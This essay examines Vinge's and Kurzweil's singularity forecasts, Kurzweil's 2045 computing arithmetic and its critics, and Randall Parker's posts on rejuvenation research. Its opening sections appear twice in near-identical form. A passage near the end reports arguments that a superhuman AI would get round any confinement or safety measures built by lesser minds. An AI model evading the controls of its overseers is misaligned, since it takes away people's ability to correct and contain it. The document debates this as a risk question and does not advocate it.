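# Randall Parker's FuturePundit on the technological singularity and Ray Kurzweil

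## The singularity forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil

FuturePundit was Randall Parker's blog on technological trends. Fight Aging! recommended it in its *Longevity Meme Newsletter, May 03 2004* because Parker followed the pace of biotechnology. The only parts of Parker's posts available to read were passages on ageing that Fight Aging! quoted in 2004 and 2007. None of them discusses Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil or machine intelligence.

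The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence, or very fast technical change, transforms human life. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea with an essay in 1993. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote the best-known book on it, *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005. Both men reasoned from the growth of computer hardware but forecast different things.

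### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), first presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, defines the singularity as the creation, through technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, when he spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind and considered that too weak, because without superhuman minds there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

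The mechanism comes from I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity would also design better machines than they could, and its successors would be better still. Vinge added a reason why forecasts stop working at that point. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what-ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and our models of how the world changes would no longer apply. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, as a wall across the future that they could not extrapolate past.

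The essay describes four routes:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so close that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the term intelligence amplification, which he thought was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

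All of these except the biological route depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected, based on that trend, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract, which is included in the copy titled *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

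Predicting a date from hardware trends requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs, which nobody knew in 1993. Vinge reports that opinions differed at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, which gives 2002 to 2032 and nearly matches Vinge's window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about thirty-three. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, parity would come around 2007 by the first group's estimate and around 2042 by the last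 group's, a wider range than Vinge's window.

Vinge also expected the software to be hard and to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In the failure he described, hardware performance curves would flatten in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. A golden age of very powerful machines would follow, but none would become self-aware. Vinge kept to his definition, saying in an interview that the blogger Socrates (2012) shared in *The Singularity and Schools* that he was "still where I was" in 1993.

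### Kurzweil's definition and the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period rather than an event. The blog Isegoria reproduces the definition from the book's first chapter: a time when technological change is so fast and "its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed." *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls this definition vaguer than Vinge's earlier one because it doesn't mention superhuman machines. Kurzweil does expect human and machine intelligence to merge, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, was already describing them joining to create something bigger than either. So a world in which people became vastly more capable through implants would satisfy both definitions, while a world of explosive growth without superhuman minds could satisfy Kurzweil's but not Vinge's.

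Kurzweil's argument for expecting such a period is the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially, with each advance speeding the next. He holds that people miss what is coming because they project progress in a straight line. Thirty steps of one unit add thirty units, whereas thirty doublings multiply the starting amount by about a billion. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) uses the same factor in its summary of the book. According to that summary, a $1,000 computer could then match an insect's brain, matching a human's would take a billion times more power, and current doubling trends would supply that power in about 20 years, which implies a doubling every eight months.

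An exponential curve has no special point on it. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* attributes the apparent "knee" to observers, whose own standards stay fixed as the curve rises past them. Commenting on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, John Armstrong argued that exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time and so should not be called a singularity. Aaronson replied that the idea also assumes that the time each burst of growth takes is shrinking exponentially. If one doubling takes a year and each later one takes nine tenths as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years, and the curve goes to infinity on a definite date. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then, as Kurzweil accepts, and Aaronson was content to let him keep the word "singularity".

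### The arithmetic behind 2045

In the book, Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it will be unable to tell it from a person. He predicts that the singularity will come around 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how he gets to the later date. The reconstruction is below, with the multiplication filled in.

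1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends more than $10¹¹ a year on computation, which should rise to $10¹² by 2030. The smaller sum is 10⁸ lots of $1,000, and 10⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ calculations per second. The larger sum buys 10²⁶.
3. Kurzweil puts the yearly output of new computing power in the early 2030s at 10²⁶ to 10²⁹. Spending of $10¹² gives the bottom of that range. To reach the top, $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁰, a thousand times the computing power assumed at the start.
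4. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people. In the early 2030s, then, industry will add a humanity's worth of computing power every year.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. A year's spending of $10¹² will buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.
6. Machines are more accurate than brains and can run at peak capacity all the time, so nonbiological intelligence will be the better kind.
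7. The early 2030s do not yet expand our intelligence enough to count as a singularity. The billionfold output of the mid-2040s does.

Kurzweil's forecast requires the price of computing to fall very fast in its final years. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, which leaves five or six months for each between about 2031 and 2045. With the eight-month doubling time implied by the 2005 trend, the same growth would take until about 2051, and with an eighteen-month doubling time, until about 2076. Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to justify the shorter time.

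AI Impacts found Kurzweil's billionfold threshold arbitrary. If the industry's yearly output equals all of humanity in the early 2030s, it is unclear why that would not already be a profound disruption. A factor of a billion might serve as an upper bound, by which something drastic should surely have happened, but that is a weaker claim than a date. Kurzweil also counts the hardware made in a year, when the comparison calls for all the hardware running that year. This error matters little if machines last only a few years.

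The serious difficulty is how hardware becomes intelligence. The argument moves almost unnoticed from counting the calculations brains perform (step 4) to calling the new machines intelligent (step 6). Computers running weather forecasts at 10²⁶ calculations per second would not have the combined intelligence of humanity. Kurzweil knew this, and wrote elsewhere in the book that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence matters more. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data.

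The software forecast is the weakest part of Kurzweil's case because it has no scale for measuring progress. He could calculate a date for the hardware from a starting price, a rate of improvement and a target, but for software he had only the rate. Nobody could say what fraction of the necessary understanding neuroscientists had in 2005, or whether twice the data meant twice the understanding. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint, that Kurzweil never measures the software's progress in years or against the hardware's, so the software might arrive on time or decades late.

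Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, rejected the 2045 date for this reason. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his argument that the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, some way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that the understanding could arrive by 2045 only if science sped up massively. Kurzweil told the philosopher David Chalmers at the 2009 Singularity Summit that we will come to understand intelligence through the engineering work of emulating a brain. The New Atlantis, which covered the meeting, doubted that copying something at a very low level would necessarily reveal its higher-level structure, and complained that Kurzweil and his followers had not explained how it would.

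The 2029 date depends on the same software argument but requires much less hardware. A single machine with the right program would be enough if it could perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the equivalent of one brain.

### The objections of McCluskey, Aaronson and Hibbard

Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator who blogs as Bayesian Investor, reviewed Kurzweil's book under the same title, *The Singularity Is Near*. McCluskey (2005) agreed that extrapolating trends such as Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) works better than most other ways of forecasting. But he distrusted the particular research results Kurzweil used to support the trends, because he did not find Kurzweil good at telling hype from value. The clearest case was nanotechnology, where Kurzweil wrote that researchers were still following the road map in Eric Drexler's dissertation and had validated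 each aspect of the designs. McCluskey, who followed the field closely, knew of no laboratory work that fitted this description, only some computer simulations that did a tiny fraction of what was needed.

One of McCluskey's smaller quibbles was with Kurzweil's claim that running conventional genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by trial and selection) for longer does not help, because their performance levels off. McCluskey answered that John Koza, who originated the related technique of genetic programming, reported results that kept improving with more computing power. If more computing power can substitute for insight, developing the software requires less neuroscience than Kurzweil thought.

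Aaronson shared Kurzweil's ethics and would have ended disease and death at the press of a button, but he did not believe Kurzweil's timetable. Part of *The Singularity Is Far* explains his choice of career more than it disputes the date. Other smart people were already thinking about the singularity, so he had less need to. He also mentions the Doomsday Argument, which holds on probabilistic grounds that we should not assume we live near the start of a very long human story, but he treats it only as a check on optimism. His main argument against the date comes from research experience. Theorists learn to respond to a question like "How can we build a human-level AI?" with an easier one that has to be answered first, and many of those were still open. They also learn that nobody can judge how far away such a goal is, any more than they can judge the distance to a summit in fog. Aaronson,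 who had worked on AI as a student, said that if forced to guess, he would say "many more centuries or millennia," though he allowed for surprises.

Those two thoughts conflict, because if nobody can judge the distance, nobody can say that it is centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, accused Aaronson in the comments of confusing his ignorance of AI's key with "a positive knowledge of its difficulty." Yudkowsky said that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before it was achieved. He didn't support Kurzweil either, since he thought Moore's law was useless for predicting when a research breakthrough would come. I think Yudkowsky had the better argument, but it leaves a very wide range of possible dates and gives no reason to choose 2029 in particular.

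## The singularity forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil

FuturePundit was Randall Parker's blog on technological trends. Fight Aging! recommended it in its *Longevity Meme Newsletter, May 03 2004* because Parker tracked the pace of biotechnology. The only passages from Parker's posts available to read were those on ageing that Fight Aging! quoted in 2004 and 2007, and none of them discusses Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil or machine intelligence.

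The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence, or very fast technical change, transforms human life. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea with a 1993 essay. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote the best-known book on it, *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005. Both men reasoned from the growth of computer hardware but forecast different things.

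### Vinge's essay of 1993

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as the creation, through technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, when he spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but believed that without superhuman minds such progress would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

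The mechanism for the singularity comes from I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too, and that its successors would be better still. Vinge added a reason why forecasts would stop working at that point. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what-ifs" in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster again would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond the animals, and our models of how the world changes would no longer apply. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, as a wall across the future that they could not extrapolate past.

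The essay describes four routes:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so close that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the term "intelligence amplification", which he thought was probably easier than building a mind from scratch. He wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

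All of these routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected this trend to lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract, which appears in the copy titled *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicts that "the human era will be ended" shortly after.

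Hardware trends can be used to predict when machines will match the human mind only if one knows how much hardware a mind needs, and in 1993 nobody did. Vinge reports that opinion was divided at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, which gives 2002 to 2032 and nearly matches Vinge's window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about thirty-three. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, parity would come around 2007 by the most optimistic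 estimate and around 2042 by the most pessimistic, a wider range than Vinge's window.

Vinge also thought the software would be hard to write and take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If the singularity failed to happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. A golden age of very powerful machines would follow, but none would become self-aware. Vinge kept to his definition, saying in an interview shared by the blogger Socrates (2012) in *The Singularity and Schools* that he was "still where I was" in 1993.

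### Kurzweil's definition and the law of accelerating returns

In the first chapter of his book, as reproduced by the blog Isegoria, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and "its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed." The definition does not mention superhuman machines, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls it vaguer than the earlier one. Kurzweil does expect human and machine intelligence to merge, and was already describing them joining to create something bigger in *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001). People becoming vastly more intelligent through implants would therefore satisfy both definitions, while explosive growth without superhuman minds could satisfy Kurzweil's but not Vinge's.

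Kurzweil bases his expectation of such a period on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially, with each advance speeding the next. He holds that people miss what is coming because they project progress in a straight line. Thirty equal steps of one unit add thirty units, whereas thirty doublings multiply the starting amount by about a billion. According to the summary of the book in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a $1,000 computer could then match an insect's brain, a billion times more power would match a human's, and current doubling trends would supply it in about 20 years. A billionfold increase in that time implies about thirty doublings, or one every eight months.

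An exponential curve has no special point on it. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* explains that the curve appears to have a "knee" because observers' own standards stay roughly fixed as it rises past them. John Armstrong, a commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, objected that exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so nothing in it should be called a singularity. Aaronson replied in the comments on *The Singularity Is Far* that the idea also assumes that the time each burst of growth takes is shrinking exponentially. If one doubling takes a year and each later one takes nine tenths as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years, and the curve goes to infinity on a definite date. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then, as Kurzweil accepts, but Aaronson was content to let him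 keep using the word "singularity".

### The arithmetic behind 2045

The book predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it cannot tell it from a person, and that the singularity will come around 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Kurzweil gets to the later date. The reconstruction, with the multiplication filled in, goes as follows.

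1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends more than $10¹¹ a year on computation, which should rise to $10¹² by 2030. The smaller sum is 10⁸ lots of $1,000, and 10⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ calculations per second. The larger sum buys 10²⁶.
3. Kurzweil puts the yearly output of new computing power in the early 2030s at 10²⁶ to 10²⁹. Spending of $10¹² gives the bottom of that range. To reach the top, $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁰, a thousand times what Kurzweil assumes at the start.
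4. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people. In the early 2030s, then, industry will add a humanity's worth of computing power every year.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. A year's spending of $10¹² will buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.
6. Machines are more accurate than brains and can run at peak capacity, so nonbiological intelligence will be the better kind.
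7. The early 2030s do not yet expand our intelligence enough to count as a singularity. The billionfold output of the mid-2040s does.

The forecast requires the price of computing to fall very fast between about 2031 and 2045. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, which leaves five or six months for each and relies on the law of accelerating returns to shorten the doubling time. At the eight-month pace of the 2005 summary, the same growth would take until about 2051, and at eighteen months until about 2076.

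AI Impacts found Kurzweil's billionfold threshold arbitrary, since the disruption might already be profound in the early 2030s if the industry's yearly output then equals the computing capacity of all humanity. A billion might serve as an upper bound, the factor by which something drastic should surely have happened, but that is a weaker claim than predicting when it will happen. Kurzweil also confuses flows with stocks, because he counts the hardware made in a year when the comparison calls for all the hardware running that year. This matters little if machines last only a few years.

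The serious difficulty is the shift from hardware to intelligence, which is easy to miss. The argument counts the calculations that brains perform (step 4) and later calls the new machines intelligent (step 6). Computers forecasting the weather at 10²⁶ calculations per second would not equal humanity's intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledged this elsewhere in the book, writing that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence matters even more. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data.

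The software argument is the weakest part of the case because it has no scale for measuring progress. Kurzweil could work out a date for hardware from a starting price, a rate of improvement and a target, but for software he had only the rate. Nobody could say what fraction of the necessary understanding neuroscientists had in 2005, or whether twice the data meant twice the understanding. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint, that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or against hardware progress, so the software might arrive on time or decades late.

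Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen rejected the 2045 date on this ground. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his argument that the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, some way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that the understanding could arrive by 2045 only if science sped up massively. Kurzweil, replying to the philosopher David Chalmers at the 2009 Singularity Summit, said that we will come to understand intelligence through the engineering work of emulating a brain. The New Atlantis, which covered the meeting, doubted that copying something at a very low level would necessarily reveal its higher-level structure, and complained that Kurzweil and his followers had not explained how it would.

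The 2029 date depends on the same software argument but requires much less hardware. A single machine with the right program would be enough if it could perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the equivalent of one brain.

### The objections of McCluskey, Aaronson and Hibbard

Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, reviewed Kurzweil's book in a piece also called *The Singularity Is Near*. McCluskey (2005) agreed that extrapolating trends such as Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, works better than most other ways of forecasting. But he did not find Kurzweil good at telling hype from value in the particular research results he used to support those trends. The clearest case was nanotechnology, where Kurzweil wrote that researchers were still following the road map in Eric Drexler's dissertation and had validated each aspect of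 the designs. McCluskey, who followed the field closely, knew of some computer simulations that did a tiny fraction of what was needed, but no laboratory work that fitted Kurzweil's description.

One of McCluskey's smaller objections concerned genetic algorithms, which are programs that evolve solutions by trial and selection. Kurzweil had written that running conventional genetic algorithms for longer does not help, because their performance levels off. McCluskey answered that John Koza, who originated the related technique of genetic programming, reported results that kept improving with more computing power. If more computing can substitute for insight, the software step needs less neuroscience than Kurzweil thought.

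Aaronson shared Kurzweil's ethics and would have pressed a button to end disease and death, but he did not believe the timetable. Part of *The Singularity Is Far* explains that he chose other work because other smart people were already thinking about the singularity, so he had less need to. He also mentions the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to argue that we should not assume we live near the start of a very long human history, but he treats it only as a check on optimism. His main argument against the date comes from research experience. Theorists faced with a question like "How can we build a human-level AI?" learn to look for an easier one whose answer they would need anyway, and plenty of those were still open. They also learn that nobody can judge how far away a goal is when the way to it is unclear. Aaronson, who had worked on AI as a student, said that, if forced to guess,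 he would say "many more centuries or millennia," but he allowed for surprises.

Those two thoughts conflict, because if nobody can judge the distance, nobody can say that it is centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a similar argument in the comments, saying that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for "a positive knowledge of its difficulty." Yudkowsky wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years away, and still did when it was five years away. He didn't support Kurzweil's forecast either, since he thought Moore's law was useless for predicting when a research breakthrough would come. Yudkowsky's argument was stronger than Aaronson's, but it leaves a very wide range of possible dates and gives no reason to favor 2029.

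Aaronson also disputed how strange the world after a singularity would be. Vinge had distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong kind that would differ in quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life at high speed would produce any human insight. Aaronson replied with a result from the theory of computation: past a certain threshold, every computing machine can simulate every other, only slower or faster, so there is a limit to what machines can express. If minds work this way, people could follow a superhuman history by playing it in extreme slow motion. This weakens Vinge's claim that human understanding would fail, though a slowed-down replay would be of little help to people who had to act as events happened.

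Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, accepted the forecast but objected to how little Kurzweil said about the dangers of AI. The book details the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology, but its section on dangers has no scenario for AI. Kurzweil does write that AI will be embedded in our bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us," and that an open free market is the best way to keep it so. Hibbard asked whose values it would reflect, since the wealthy and powerful would have it first. Without regulation, he argued, the gaps in intelligence between people could grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets. He also noted that Kurzweil had just co-written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so Kurzweil did not trust openness with every dangerous technology.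 Kurzweil's chapter of responses to critics discusses regulation, but only whether it would slow progress.

Kurzweil argues that no purely technical strategy will work against hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always get round a lesser one's measures. Vinge had said the same about confining such an intelligence. Hibbard replied that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to get round the measures, then use such machines to find and eliminate those that break the rules. Vinge had also considered built-in rules. He expected that any strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than rivals without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The disagreement is about whether making AI safe makes it less capable, and Kurzweil's book does not settle it. McCluskey called Kurzweil's attitude to the risks of AI complacent.

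### The dates in late 2026

Vinge's window has four years left. The thirty years given in his abstract ended in 2023 without a singularity in his sense. Max More records in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge died on March 20, 2024.

Kurzweil has kept both dates. He told Science Friday that he had predicted 2029 back in 1999, and Boyers, in *Artificial Intelligence at Human Level by 2029?*, quotes him giving the same year for human-level AI, including emotional intelligence. International Business Times reported that *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger. His standard for 2029 has risen, however. In 2005 it was the Turing test. He mentioned both the Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI) to Science Friday, describing AGI as a computer's ability to do basically anything a human can. In a video summarised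 in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he sets the Turing test aside because it only requires matching an ordinary person, and instead requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard than Kurzweil. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would come three to six years later. Kurzweil's expert in thousands of fields is much closer to full AGI, which would arrive between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. On comparable definitions, then, Legg's forecast is a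 little later than Kurzweil's. The forecast of Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, is no later than Kurzweil's. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI predictions against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, whose six-month predictions took six to 18 months to come true. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years also took up to three times as long, the range would become two to nine years, though it is a large assumption that the pattern holds for a much longer forecast. Aaronson's centuries or millennia now look badly wrong. Todd credits the progress to pretraining,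 reinforcement learning, more computing when models answer, and the software that turns models into agents. He does not list brain scanning, which was part of Kurzweil's route. Kurzweil may turn out to be right about 2029, but for reasons closer to those McCluskey took from Koza.

There is less evidence against which to check the 2045 forecast. Kurzweil now predicts a millionfold expansion of intelligence by that year, but his 2005 figure of a billion described the yearly output of computing power, so the two figures measure different things. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* summarises a 2024 New York Times interview in which he restated the date, still pointing to a graph of computing power. The first part of his earlier calculation that can be checked is the price he predicted for the early 2030s, $1,000 for 10¹⁷ calculations per second.

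## What Parker wrote about accelerating technology

Like Kurzweil, Parker compared other technologies with computers, but with medicine in mind. In 2004 and 2007, Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for research against ageing, quoted Parker's posts about rejuvenation therapy, which would repair the bodily damage of ageing rather than just slow it. All the quoted posts draw on Aubrey de Grey, a University of Cambridge researcher who held that medicine could make old people young again.

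De Grey called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. In a statement that appears in Fight Aging!'s *Calorie Restriction In The Local Press* (2004), he described ageing as molecular damage that the processes keeping us alive produce as a side effect, and that causes disease once enough has built up. Most researchers on ageing hoped to slow the build-up. De Grey thought this misguided because nobody understands the underlying processes well enough to improve them, and because slowing the damage could never make anyone younger. He thought treating the diseases of old age as they appear would eventually fail, since the damage underneath keeps growing. He proposed leaving the processes alone and repairing the damage before it reached a harmful level.

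### The posts of 2004

In March 2004 Parker reported de Grey's claim that the first person who would live to 1,000 was already 45. De Grey also thought ageing was barbaric, and Parker added, "Aubrey is right," in the passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *FuturePundit on Aubrey de Grey*. Because that comment follows the moral judgement, it is weak evidence that Parker also accepted the prediction.

The number is less extreme than it sounds. A person aged 45 in 2004 turns 90 in about 2049, so the first useful treatments would have to arrive by roughly then. They would only need to give the patient enough extra time to reach the next improvement, not a thousand years. De Grey expected the public to change its mind once genetic engineering, stem cells and other therapies let mice live much longer.

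Two months later Parker wrote about mice that a Swedish team had engineered with a broken repair mechanism for the DNA in their mitochondria. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that break down sugars for energy, and they carry a few genes of their own. The mice aged faster and had less than half the normal life expectancy. Scientists already knew that this DNA deteriorates with age, but not whether the deterioration causes ageing or results from it. The lead scientist had expected it to be a result.

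Parker offered two explanations, which Fight Aging! quoted at length. The mutations might destroy genes that cells need to produce energy, causing the cells to fail. Or they might disrupt sugar metabolism in a way that releases free radicals, reactive molecules that damage whatever is near them. Under this second explanation, which was de Grey's, a fairly small number of defective cells could damage all their neighbours. Parker called such cells "mini-toxic waste sites" and suggested calling in the Environmental Protection Agency.

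De Grey wanted someone to fund the reverse experiment, which would move the mitochondrial genes into the nucleus of a mouse cell, clone mice from it, and measure how long they live. Parker thought they might live much longer, which would strengthen the case for a similar gene therapy in people. The Swedish result doesn't show that preventing this damage would extend life, because normal mice may not accumulate enough of it to die of it. De Grey's experiment would do much to settle that question.

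Another post dealt with money. Fight Aging! quoted it without a date, under the same title, *FuturePundit on Aubrey de Grey*, and linked it to a debate that took place in January 2004, according to Fight Aging!'s *Transcript of "Is Aging a Disease"* (2004). In the blog's numbering, the Fight Aging! post falls between *The Speculist on "Is Aging a Disease?"* (2004), which has a comment from 17 February, and *Reporting on TransVision 2004*, about a conference held that summer. It was therefore very probably published between February and August 2004.

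Parker complained that rejuvenation research got far too little money. He wrote that less than 3% of the yearly budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would give tens or hundreds of millions more people a chance of becoming young again. A speaker in a July 2004 webcast, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Alzheimer's Versus Aging Research* (2004), said that six cents of every hundred dollars the NIH spent on research went to the basic biology of ageing. That is 0.06%, a fiftieth of Parker's ceiling. According to the webcast, federal spending on this biology was about $10 million a year, and fifty times that is $500 million. The Methuselah Mouse Prize, a private award for long-lived mice, had just passed $400,000 in cash and pledges.

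Spending fifty times as much would not make research fifty times faster. Fight Aging!'s *What's Really Delaying the Defeat of Aging?* gives an estimate, apparently de Grey's own, that ten to twenty times more money would have about tripled the pace of research. Parker's claim can still hold with returns that poor, since he promised only a better chance for more people. Fight Aging!'s author agreed that the field needed more money but wanted it to come from private sources.

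### The argument of 2007

In November 2007 Parker gave a reason for thinking that the moment had come, in a passage that appears in Fight Aging!'s *FuturePundit on the Repair of Aging*.

1. People persuaded themselves that ageing was a good thing because they could do nothing about it. That made sense while death from ageing really was inevitable.
2. Biotechnology is now advancing at an accelerating rate. DNA sequencers and microfluidic devices, which are chips that handle tiny volumes of fluid, are becoming more powerful "in ways analogous to the rate of progress with computers."
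3. Goals that used to seem unattainable are therefore worth pursuing, and ageing is "a solvable problem."
4. Treatments that reverse ageing will arrive within the lifetimes of at least some people now alive, and sooner if the public realises that they are possible.

The date is so loose that nobody will be able to call the forecast wrong this century, since a child born in 2007 could easily live into the 2090s. De Grey had been much bolder, arguing in 2004 that science could get there within twenty years, given public support and better funding. That period has passed. Parker agreed with de Grey that it could be done but committed himself to far less about when.

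Parker was right about the instruments. Sequencing a human genome cost millions of dollars in 2007 and now costs hundreds. It is less certain that better instruments make aging a solvable problem. Kurzweil's case for brain scanning has a similar gap, because twice the data need not mean twice the understanding. Parker's argument was less vulnerable to this objection. If de Grey was right, doctors could repair damage without first understanding all of metabolism, much as a mechanic can replace a worn part without being able to design the car. They would still have to know which damage matters, and biologists learn that by changing one thing in a mouse and waiting for the mouse to grow old.

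### What faster instruments leave slow

With a sequencer, a laboratory can check within days whether a new gene was inserted in the intended place. A microfluidic chip can run many small tests at once on very little material. Neither tool shortens experiments that measure lifespan. When Korean researchers lengthened the lives of worms in 2004 by extending their telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, Fight Aging! told its readers to expect results from similar experiments in mice in three to four years. Human trials that count deaths take much longer because people age over decades.

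Computer engineers call the formula for this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). Suppose a therapy needs five years of laboratory work and ten years of trials and approvals. Instruments that make the laboratory work ten times faster cut the total from 15 years to 10.5, making the whole process about 1.4 times faster. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the therapy would still need ten years. These figures are only an illustration, but a commenter on Fight Aging!'s *Ray Kurzweil and Radical Life Extension* also put the tests and approvals that US regulators require at ten years. For this and other reasons, the commenter thought biomedical research "more linear than exponential".

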